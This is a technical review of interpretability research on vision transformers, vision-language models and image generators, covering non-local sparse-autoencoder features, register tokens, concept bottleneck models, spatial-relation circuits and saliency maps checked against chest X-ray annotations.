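Even when a feature fires on patches, they may be the wrong ones to look at. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, with about eight active per token. They then examined which features a simple ImageNet classifier relied on when given DINOv2's tokens. They measured a feature's importance for a class by multiplying its average activation by the weight the classifier gives to its direction.

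For the classes rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fired broadly across the background but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. When they removed the rabbit, the feature stopped firing on the grass. A user who saw only the activation map would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

They compared the activation map with a masking map made by RISE, using the feature's activation as the score:

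R_i = average of f(x ⊙ m) over the masks m that leave pixel i visible

Here x ⊙ m is the masked picture and f is the activation. Each map took 8,000 runs of the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that the feature's total activation is 4 whenever the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and that each mask hides the rabbit with probability ½. The rabbit's pixels then get a score of 4. The grass gets 2, because the rabbit is visible in half of the masks that leave the grass visible. The masking map is therefore brightest on the rabbit, where the activation map is dark. Only the difference between the scores matters, since the grass scores 2 even though hiding it has no effect.

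The evidence for "Elsewhere" features is qualitative. Fel and colleagues show example maps for the three animals and describe the pattern as consistent across a wide range of classes. The examples are convincing evidence that a feature can fire far from its cause, but they do not establish how common this is.

Fel and colleagues also interpret the pattern as a kind of logic, in which the feature means "this patch is not the object, but the object exists." The feature would then represent a relation between a patch and the rest of the picture. Another possibility is that the hole in the map comes partly from the autoencoder and not from a negation in DINOv2. The autoencoder keeps only a few features per token, so on the rabbit itself, features for ears and fur may displace the "Elsewhere" feature. Checking that feature's value on the rabbit before the autoencoder selects which features to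 keep would help decide between these explanations.

A network might spread information about a rabbit over the grass because the classifier uses the average of all the patch tokens together with the class token, so evidence for "rabbit" counts equally whichever patch token holds it. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the information also helps when something partly hides the animal.

### Tracing a feature to its cause

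In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) propose attributing a feature's activation to the input patches instead of showing where the feature fires. They trained an autoencoder for each layer of a CLIP image encoder. For a given feature, they start from its activation at a patch, use AttnLRP to propagate relevance back through the autoencoder and the transformer, and colour the input patches by the relevance each receives.

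Han and colleagues named one feature "Despair". It was most active on a patch of background floor, while the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to them, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Attribution also showed that another feature, which looked like a detector of open mouths, needed eyes and a nose as well, so they describe it as a "roaring face".

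An insertion test of the maps measured how quickly the feature's activation returned as patches were added back. Adding patches in order of attribution restored it considerably faster than adding them in order of activation, and AttnLRP did better than Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient. Attribution helped a little even for features that fire on their cause.

To see how often the two kinds of map disagree, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, non-local features were rare, and all were active only on the class token. Their share then rose to a peak of about 14 per cent in layer 22. Many of the non-local features in the higher layers were abstract, such as "knight in armour" and "three". Three is a property of several objects taken together, so its feature unsurprisingly has no natural place in the image to fire.

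The 14 per cent is a rough estimate. With 100 features, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 per cent, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also differ from the rest, because the study used a Matryoshka autoencoder. This kind of autoencoder learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, so its earliest features tend to be the most general. Still, about 86 of the 100 features at the peak fired where their cause was, so an activation map is usually a reasonable first guess at the cause's location.

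The remedy also depends on an attribution method and has that method's weaknesses. Han and colleagues counted a feature as non-local if its activation map disagreed with its attribution map, so an error by AttnLRP could make a local feature look non-local. The insertion test helps somewhat, but it measures the feature on mostly blank pictures. AttnLRP also scores each patch separately, so for "Despair" it can divide the relevance between the pills and the face, but it would take an interaction score for the two to show that the feature needs both.

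Changing the picture is a more direct way to test what a feature responds to. Klotz and colleagues built pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in a single attribute, for example the same bird with a solid belly and with a striped one. They first matched features to human labels, then checked whether the features matched to "striped" switched on and those matched to "solid" switched off. For the attribute added to the picture, the response is

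δ = (1 if any matched feature is on after the change) − (1 if any was on before)

where each bracket counts as 0 if no matched feature is on. A good set of features gives an average close to 1 for the added attribute and close to −1 for the removed one. This test needs no map at all. Klotz and colleagues also applied a version of the randomisation test and found that, among the measures they compared, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes. A feature that is on in the right pictures may therefore be following something that merely accompanies the attribute.

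### Tokens that stop describing their patch

Some tokens keep almost no information about the image patch they started from. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) found them by investigating bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2. These tokens had vectors about ten times as long as normal. In the largest DINOv2 model, they made up 2.37 per cent of the patch tokens and emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in background areas where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

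Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens to compare the information in ordinary and outlier tokens. The models predicted a patch's exact position correctly 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but far better for identifying what was in the picture. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a classifier that used one outlier token was 79.1 per cent accurate, compared with 17.1 per cent for one ordinary token and 87.3 per cent for the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

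Training the models with a few extra input tokens, called registers, removed the outliers and made the attention maps smoother. The registers start from learned values, and the network discards them at the end. DINOv2 also became better at finding objects without labels, with its score on one collection rising from 35.3 to 55.4, but OpenCLIP's score on the same test fell slightly.

The position of an outlier is also partly arbitrary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and shows that changing these neurons' activations can move the outliers elsewhere. Moving them onto misleading text in pictures erased the local information there and made the model 43 per cent more robust to attacks that use such text. If an experimenter can choose where the model stores information about the whole image, that location is poor evidence of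 where the information came from.

A bright speck in an attention map may not mean the same thing in every network. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but in the next smaller one they tested, some tokens attracted a lot of attention without being outliers, that is, without having unusually long vectors. They also found outliers in several small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated outliers with large models. The outliers behaved differently in two transformers that reduce the grid in stages, and in one of these, PVT, their position could be recovered from them perfectly.

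Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features in DINOv2 that were active only on register tokens, compared with one that was active only on the class token. The register features in their examples responded to the lighting, motion blur, lens effects or artistic style of the whole picture. An activation map drawn over the patches would be dark for all of these features, even when the property, such as blur, is visible everywhere in the picture.

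*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) compares registers and outliers directly and reports a large difference, but its results are hard to interpret. Varma and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the two kinds of token in layer 8 of the small DINOv2 models. Switching off the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for outlier features. They conclude that register features are far more important to the model.

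But switching off the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.05 per cent, so the drop is weak evidence about the particular features. The autoencoders kept only six features per token, so if the selection was made within each token, the top five and bottom five would share at least four. Varma and colleagues offer another explanation, that the registers work as a shared store with little spare capacity. Replacing one of the four registers with its average had little effect, but replacing two reduced the similarity by about half.

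It is also doubtful that the tokens selected in this study were true outliers. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37 per cent of patch tokens with the longest vectors, but Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest DINOv2 models, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in the small one. The selected tokens may just have been ordinary tokens with slightly longer vectors, which would explain why removing their features had so little effect.

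Varma and colleagues also conclude that outlier features represent texture and background. They had a vision-language model describe the patches where each feature was most active. Since outliers usually sit on uniform background, the model would describe background even if the tokens held information about the whole scene. A comparison of the features with text concepts in CLIP supported the descriptions. Still, the labels rest largely on the assumption that a feature represents what is in the patches where it is most active, which the "Elsewhere" features contradict.

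### How widely a feature gathers information

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured this for every feature in an autoencoder without tracing its causes. They cut two overlapping crops from a picture, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically. The shared patches contain identical pixels in both crops, but their positions in the frame and a thin strip of surroundings differ. A feature that responds to the contents of a patch should stay on that patch.

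Outliers did not stay put. In the CLIP L/14 model, the attention paid to outlier tokens moved by an average of 4.4 patches between the crops, compared with 1.3 for the attention paid to other tokens. Ro and colleagues then applied the same idea to each feature:

score = (1 / KD) Σ_m EMD(M₁, M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the feature's activation maps on the shared patches, each rescaled to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance the activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. D is the diagonal of the shared area, and the sum runs over the K = 5 pictures in which the feature is strongest. In this model, the cutoff between low and high scores was 0.20, or a movement of about four patches.

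About 15 per cent of the features in CLIP L/14 had high scores, compared with 29 per cent in the smaller B/16 and 32 per cent in a version of L/14 that takes larger pictures. These features were much more active on outlier tokens than on others. Ro and colleagues conclude that high-scoring features gather information from the whole picture, while low-scoring ones describe something local.

The results of removing each group of features from the tokens partly support this. In B/16, removing the low-scoring features reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 74.8 to 64.9 per cent and the score for outlining objects and surfaces from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the high-scoring features slightly improved both. In the L/14 version for larger pictures, removing the low-scoring features raised the classifier's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.9 per cent but lowered the outlining score from 24.9 to 15.5. Removing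 the high-scoring features lowered the outlining score only to 24.0. The high-scoring features can therefore carry a good deal of information about what the picture shows, but they contribute much less to locating it.

The score measures whether a feature moves, which can differ from whether it fires away from its cause. An "Elsewhere" feature that always fires across the grass around a rabbit would probably stay there when the crop shifts by one patch. It would then get a low score and count as local, even though the rabbit causes it to fire. The 15 per cent for L/14 does not confirm Han and colleagues' 14 per cent, because the two numbers count different things.

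### Named concepts in the wrong place

Concept bottleneck models avoid having to guess a feature's name because their designers choose the concepts in advance. In a model that identifies birds, for example, the network is trained to score concepts such as "red wing" or "hooked bill" from the picture. A second, usually simple, classifier then names the bird from these scores alone. A user can read the scores and correct a wrong one, but the network may compute the "red wing" score from parts of the picture outside the wing.

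Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced the concepts back to pixels. The map for the wing concept covered the entire bird, and several attribution methods failed to place "leg colour" on the leg. They suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to the task, so the maps could be at fault. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar results with LRP, whose maps often highlighted the bird's eye. In one model, the maps for a brown back, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head were all similar, even though the last is a relation between two parts.

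The training labels may explain this. In the usual version of the CUB collection of bird photographs, every picture of a species has the same concept labels, so a network can get "striped breast" right by recognising the species from its head, even if the breast is out of view. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions against concluding that these models can't learn concepts from the right regions before they have been tested with labels for individual pictures. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares the two kinds of label. With species-level labels, the most active patches were often on the head, even for concepts unrelated to it. With labels for each picture, they were closer to the right part, especially for bill shape and wing colour.

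Better labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. In November 2026, *CBM-Bench* reported that even when models had very accurate concept scores, little of their maps' total score fell inside the labelled regions. The amount, and sometimes the ranking of the models, depended on the attribution method. The benchmark also tests models without maps, using pictures of birds in which one concept has been replaced by another. The models generally failed to detect either the new concept or the absence of the old one. This is stronger evidence that they had learned combinations of concepts that usually occur together.

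Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, tried to build concept locations into the model. Their network computes a map for each concept from the image features, then combines the maps with a summary of the image to score the concepts. A penalty during training discourages maps that spread over the whole image. On RIVAL-10, an image dataset with outlines for 18 visual attributes, the model identified classes with 99.1 per cent accuracy and concepts with 90.2 per cent.

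The improvement in location was less clear. The concept maps overlapped the outlines with an intersection over union of 16.21 per cent, slightly below the 17.13 per cent of an earlier model called CSS. The new model scored higher on compact IoU, which divides the overlap by the area of the map alone, with 44.57 against 39.32. A small dot anywhere inside the right outline gets a perfect score on this measure, so it favours a model trained to produce small maps. The CSS maps were also drawn with Grad-CAM, so the comparison tests the drawing method as well as the model. The results on the bird photographs were more encouraging. Correcting wrong concept scores by hand improved the new model's answers but made those of CSS worse.

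Training directly on outlined regions seems to work better. The model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) learns to place its concept maps on regions that people have marked. For regions smaller than 1 per cent of the picture, it hit the right place 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 to 52.1 per cent for three other models. Without this training, the advantage largely disappeared. On five of the study's six datasets, *SL-CBM* did worse than every model trained with concept labels.

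Both approaches produce maps inside the network, after its layers have mixed information from different parts of the image. A map trained to light up on the wing may therefore contain information from the head, just as the grass tokens contain information about the rabbit. Masking the head and checking whether the wing score changes would test for this. Training on regions also requires someone to decide which region belongs to each concept. For "bill shorter than head", an annotator could outline the bill, the head or both, and would outline the same parts if the bill were longer than the head.

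## Left, right, above and below in models that read or draw images

The answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" depends on the positions of the two objects' patches, which a vision transformer gets only from its position encoding.

### How position enters the model

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder that turns image patches into tokens, a small connector, and a language model that processes these tokens together with the words of the question. The patches arrive as a list in reading order. In a grid with W columns, the patch in row r and column c is number rW + c, counting from 0. With 24 columns, patch 30 is next to patch 31 and directly above patch 54, but the vertical relation can't be determined from the list alone.

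LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, adds a learned position vector to each patch. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, plotted these vectors in two dimensions and found them arranged in rows and columns, so training had recovered the grid. Qwen2.5-VL uses rotary position encoding instead. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the patch's position, with one part of the vector for the column and another for the row. If we write the column part of a query and a key as complex numbers q and k, their match is

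match = Re[q k* e^(i(m − n)θ)]

where m and n are the two columns, θ is a fixed angle, k* is the complex conjugate of k, and Re takes the real part. The columns matter only through their difference. Suppose θ is 0.1, q is 1 and k is i. If the cup's query comes from five columns to the left of the plate's key, the match is sin(−0.5), or −0.48. If the cup is five columns to the right, the match is +0.48. With k = 1, the match would be 0.88 on both sides and carry no direction.

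Attention adds the plate's value vector to the cup's token in an amount that depends on the match, so the side the plate is on affects the cup's token. For a simplified attention layer without the softmax, Li and colleagues derived that "left" and "right" shift this token in opposite directions, while "in front" and "behind" act through other dimensions.

They checked this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with photographs of pairs of household objects, subtracting the average token of one object from that of the other. The resulting vectors for "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, and the vectors for "in front" and "behind" were roughly at right angles to them. The pattern broke down without the rotary encoding. Mixing tokens from "right" photographs into "left" ones clearly made the model's answers worse, but mixing in tokens from "behind" photographs did not.

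If each object's tokens also contain the direction of the other object, the model might need only one object's tokens to answer a question about both. When Li and colleagues overwrote one object's tokens with the other's, the average probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. A saliency map that colours only one object could then be faithful for a question about both.

The directional signal seems to be weak. For objects side by side, the row part of the vectors in Qwen2-VL-2B contributed about 1.5 times as much to attention as the column part, although only the columns distinguish left from right. Li and colleagues sped up the slowest rotations, which barely change across an image. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on the household objects from 53.2 to 58.3 per cent in the 2B model and from 87.8 to 89.0 per cent in the 7B model. The improvement fits their account,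 but it is small in the larger model.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) edits the encoder's position code in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 without changing the picture's content. The results suggest that this code determines the direction held in the image tokens, and that the middle layers of the language model then carry that direction to the answer. The study did not test this chain as a whole. Mirroring the code also affected more than direction, since it made Qwen2.5-VL worse at counting.

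### Does the model have to locate the objects?

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model must locate two objects exactly before it can judge their relation. They used 614 photographs in which one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. For each photograph, the models drew one box around the target object and one around the reference object, and separately chose the relation from four options. The box score is the success rate averaged over three thresholds of overlap with the true box.

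Then, just before the image tokens entered the language model, they replaced an object's tokens with an average image token computed from ImageNet. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Tokens replaced | Share of the image (%) | Target box (%) | Reference box (%) | Relation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and a border one token wide | 6.7 | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
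| Random | 6.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 6.5 | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and a border one token wide | 10.2 | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random | 10.2 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 95.1 |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw an accurate box around the target, but it judged the relation almost as well as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries.

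This is convincing as a claim about the boxes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model has to locate the objects at all, because the tokens were replaced after the vision encoder had processed the image. The reference object's tokens may already have contained the direction of the target, as Li and colleagues' account predicts, and the main experiment never removed both objects together. The patch of average tokens might also have revealed where the missing object had been. The border results suggest that some of the information was in the surrounding background, since replacing the border as well did more damage than replacing the same number of random tokens.

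Almost all the evidence comes from Qwen. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the correct relation 24.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among four options, and the 13B version did so 40.2 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues also looked at which layers of Qwen's language model hold the information. A linear probe recovered each image token's grid position best at about layer 10. For the answer itself, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. The correct relation stayed near chance until after layer 19, then rose to about 97 per cent. The logit lens can miss an answer stored in another form, so the relation may be present earlier.

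Next, they blocked attention from all the tokens after the image to the object tokens. Blocking it in every layer badly damaged performance on both tasks, so the relation does depend on those tokens. When they blocked it in groups of four layers, the boxes depended most on layers 16 to 23, while the relation depended on several early and middle groups.

Finally, they looked for the attention heads involved. They erased the target from a photograph by filling in the background, then copied the output of one head at a time from the original photograph into the run on the edited one. If L is the model's error on the correct answer, a head's score is

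(L_erased − L_copied) / (L_erased − L_original)

which is 1 if the head restores everything that was lost with the object. Only two of the ten strongest heads for boxes were also among the ten strongest for relations. But removing the important heads for boxes strongly reduced accuracy on relations too, so the two tasks share more than this overlap suggests. A head could also score well just by signalling that the object exists. Moving the object to the other side, instead of erasing it, would be a better test of whether a head carries direction. *Attention in Space* (2026) also reports that heads specialised for space are scarcer than those for other functions, and that removing the specialised heads it identified lowers performance.

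### Positions that bind properties to objects

A model answering a question about a cup and a plate also has to keep track of which properties belong to which object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B does this with "position IDs", internal labels for places in the picture that do not depend on what is there.

In the main experiment, a picture might contain a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, with the unfinished caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The correct next word is "blue". Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 identify the position of the object the caption has not mentioned. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then use that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

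To separate the two steps, Assouel and colleagues used a second picture in which the objects had changed places, so the blue circle was on the left. They copied the output of the position heads from this picture into the run on the original, which has a red square on the left. This pushed the answer towards "red", so the heads had carried over the place, not the colour. When the second picture instead had a new object in the same place as the blue circle, copying the output of the later heads carried over the new object's colour.

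They also exchanged the labels of two objects in a grid of four. They calculated the average difference D between the keys at positions A and B over many pictures, then changed the keys in layers 21 to 28:

K_A′ = K_A + D, K_B′ = K_B − D

When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model now gave the colour of the object at B in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the positions. This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels, because D comes from an average over different objects and so contains little information about any one of them.

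Weak labels also help explain mistakes. In grids of nine objects, the model was 99 per cent accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, but 89 per cent accurate when objects shared them. Replacing the state that held the target's position with an average from the easier pictures raised accuracy on the harder ones to 94 per cent. In grids of 16, the same change raised accuracy from 59 to 70 per cent, while accuracy on the easier pictures was 79 per cent.

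A model could work out "left of" from two of the position labels described by Assouel and colleagues, who did not study relations themselves. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests relations with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat. Its interventions suggest that similar "spatial IDs" determine the positions a model assigns to the objects. According to *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), some recent studies find the spatial information bound to the words for the objects, others find it carried mainly by the image tokens, and others find it passing through the words of the question. These findings may describe successive stages of one process, but nobody seems to have traced it from start to finish.

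### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map can miss much of how a model chooses which object to describe. Among the heads that Assouel and colleagues identified, the retrieval heads attend mainly to the object the model is about to describe, so their map looks sensible. The position heads determine which object that is, but they attend mainly to the caption's description of the previous object, so a map drawn over the image would show little of that step.

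*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a model's attention does not match its text. The benchmark contains 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in the colour, presence or position of one to five objects. The paper compares attention maps with token activation maps, which also show which parts of a picture are linked to a generated word, and describes two failures. In one, the model places almost no attention on the changed region and apparently guesses. In the other, its attention falls on the right region but the text gets the attribute wrong, for example by naming the wrong colour.

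A map can help detect the first failure, but in the second it looks the same as it would for a correct answer. Lv and colleagues call the second failure a post-hoc rationalisation, in which the text overrides the visual information. A simpler possibility is that the model misread the attribute, like the Relation Network that located a small red object but classified it as brown. Lv and colleagues give examples of the failures but do not report how often each occurs.

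They attribute the first failure to attention to the image fading as the model writes out its reasoning. In Qwen2.5-VL, the early layers place a lot of weight on the system prompt, and the weight on image tokens falls steadily with each step. A remedy that strengthens visual attention raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of consistent answers from 38.2 to 43.8 per cent. The remedy also weakens some feed-forward layers and compares the picture with a partly masked copy, so stronger visual attention may account for only part of this gain.

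The benchmark's other scores need careful interpretation. Lv and colleagues asked each model both whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0 per cent of the easy pairs and 22.8 per cent of the hard ones. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs, perhaps because a model that misses a small change can consistently call the pictures the same. The score for faithful reasoning compares the model's text with the true differences, so it measures whether the reasoning is correct, not whether the model used it to reach the answer.

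### Rewarding a model for good maps

If a model looks in the wrong place, one could train it to look in the right one. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, did this with maps that are cheap enough to compute during training. For image token p, the score is

c_p = Σ α_p (u · W h_p)

where the sum runs over all layers and heads, α_p is the attention weight on the token, h_p is the token's vector, W combines the head's value and output matrices, and u is the direction that raises the score of the next word. Suppose one head places a weight of 0.5 on the cup, whose contents would add 0.2 to the word's score, and 0.1 on the plate, whose contents would add 3. The cup gets 0.1 and the plate 0.3, although a plain attention map would highlight the cup. The final map leaves out negative scores.

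Gong and colleagues tested these maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any special training. Deleting the top 5 per cent of pixels in COCO photographs reduced the model's normalised score to 71.0, compared with 76.4 for AttnLRP, the next best method. At 30 per cent, the scores were 50.3 and 52.9. AttnLRP did slightly better when they added back the top 30 per cent, scoring 45.7 against 45.2, and its lead was larger on a second collection, at 39.7 against 35.9. These are good results for a method that needs no backward pass.

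The formula counts only what the final position reads directly from the image. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* cites evidence that Qwen3-VL-4B reads spatial relations through the words of the question, a route this formula would miss. Gong and colleagues do trace one indirect route, by multiplying the attention from the answer to the model's written reasoning by the attention from that reasoning to the image.

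The training used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the image region needed to answer it. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training favoured those with higher rewards for a correct answer, the right format, and the share of the model's map inside the box. In the 7B model, the average share inside the box rose from 19.3 to 30.1 per cent, and the brightest point fell inside it 38.6 per cent of the time, up from 24.5. Similar training without the map reward reached 25.3 and 32.6 per cent, so the map reward accounts for only about half of the improvement.

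The trained model also answered better, so better maps went along with better use of the pictures. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model scored 1.5 points higher than the version without the map reward and only 0.6 points higher than a version trained on the map reward alone.

None of this by itself makes the maps faithful. The reward measures agreement with a person's box, so it directly encourages plausible maps. A model could earn the reward by increasing the direct contribution of the boxed patches while other information reached the answer by a route that the formula leaves out. Gong and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests only on the untrained model, so the results cannot rule this out.

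The noise test gives some independent evidence. Mild noise inside the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points and the original model's by 10.0, so training made the answers depend more on the boxed regions. But strong noise outside the boxes lowered both models' accuracy by 15.4 points, so the trained model apparently relied no less on the rest of the image.

The reward for a correct box also doesn't help the model tell "left" from "right", because the same box is correct for both. The model learns the difference only from the reward for a correct answer.

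### How an image generator draws "left of"

An image generator has to turn the words "left of" into a layout. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. The prompt influences the image tokens through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the words.

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes. The prompts used eight directions, in phrases such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The models differed in their text encoder, the network that turns words into vectors for the image tokens to use. One version gave every word a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. Without that code, the model could not distinguish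 "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square", and its accuracy on relations was about 21 per cent instead of 84.

With random word vectors, two heads do most of the work. Head 8 in layer 2 reads the relation word. If e_p is the position code of patch p on the canvas and w is the vector for the relation word, the match is

match(p) = (W_q e_p) · (W_k w)

where W_q and W_k produce the query and the key. For "above", the match is highest at the top of the canvas and declines smoothly towards the bottom. The pattern for "below and right" is the sum of the patterns for "below" and "right". The head is active from the first step, when the canvas contains only noise, and marks where the first object in the sentence should go. Head 3 in layer 4 becomes active later and connects the marked patches to the word for the object's shape.

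Interventions support this account. Removing head 8's attention to the relation words lowered accuracy on relations from 67 to 33 per cent, while doing the same to other heads had almost no effect. Removing head 3's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues also fed head 8's output and the position codes directly into head 3, which was enough to make the marked patches attend to the word "square".

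Here a relation does have a recognisable map, since head 8's maps for "above" and "below" differ. Each map marks a region of the canvas for one object, so the model seems to turn the relation into positions before it draws anything. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) found a similar horizontal gradient in the attention of small models that match pictures with captions. Removing the gradient made the models worse at telling left from right.

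The mechanism changed when Wang and colleagues used T5, a pretrained language model, as the text encoder. T5 mixes information between words before the image tokens attend to them. Hiding the relation word from the image tokens had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on relations by 50 per cent. In "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", the vector for "square" also contains "lower left". Subtracting the average "lower left" component from that vector and adding three times the "lower right" component moved the objects to match the new relation without changing their shapes or colours. A map of the attention to the words "lower left" would therefore miss the relation, for much the same reason that an activation map of an "Elsewhere" feature misses the rabbit.

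The T5 version was also more sensitive to wording. Adding "the" before the second object reduced its accuracy on relations from 81 to 50 per cent, while the version with random vectors stayed at about 85. The extra word changed T5's vector for the second object in a way that resembled a change of direction. Averaged over all eight relations, the first object appeared 34 pixels to the left of the second in pictures 128 pixels wide, when the average should have been close to zero.

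Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to the model reading both the relation and the object from a single word. Their results with CLIP's text encoder suggest that this is not the whole explanation. That version also reads the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet adding "the" did not reduce its accuracy.

It is unclear to what extent generators trained on ordinary pictures use these circuits. Wang and colleagues tested PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model, on 30 pairs of objects, and it drew relations with more than trivial accuracy for only eight of them. They hid one word at a time in its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns.

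## Saliency maps checked against medical scans

A tumour or an inflamed part of a lung, unlike the relation "left of", occupies a region of the image that a radiologist can outline. Saliency maps ought therefore to work better on medical scans than on relations, and researchers can compare them with the radiologist's outline.

### Chest X-rays with marked abnormalities

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images with any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) outlined, and the other has 14,863 images with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The researchers trained two convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to answer only whether the condition was present. They tested eight attribution methods: the gradient,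 SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels.

They scored each map as a set of guesses about which pixels lie inside the outline. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map highlights. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map gets 1, and a random map gets roughly the outline's share of the picture, so scores from the two collections are not directly comparable.

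| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (lowest of the eight) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| XRAI (highest of the eight) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all outlines or boxes in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The most damaging comparison is with the average outline, which is the same for every patient and contains no information about the network. Only XRAI clearly beat it. These conditions tend to appear in similar parts of the chest, so a fixed outline can score well. XRAI's scores on pneumothorax also varied widely, with a mean of 0.224 and a standard deviation of 0.240.

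The gap to the last row is less surprising, because the networks in that row learned from the outlines and the classifiers did not. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using such a network to find the abnormality, but the network's outline would not explain why a separate classifier gave its answer.

XRAI failed the randomisation test on both collections, while Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation's pass fits the finding of Sixt and colleagues that it does respond to the early layers, all of which this test randomised. On the pneumonia pictures, a random network's SmoothGrad maps matched the boxes better than the trained network's maps did.

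Arun and colleagues also trained InceptionV3 twice and compared the two networks' maps using SSIM. XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, scoring 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad's were the least repeatable, scoring 0.176 and 0.270. XRAI may have scored high partly because its maps depend only weakly on the network's weights. A low score is also ambiguous, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ.

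### Radiologists as the benchmark

Perfect overlap is a harsh standard, since two radiologists would rarely draw the same outline. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and their colleagues therefore compared saliency maps with radiologists. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they tested seven widely used methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. The maps consistently did worse than the radiologists, and the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

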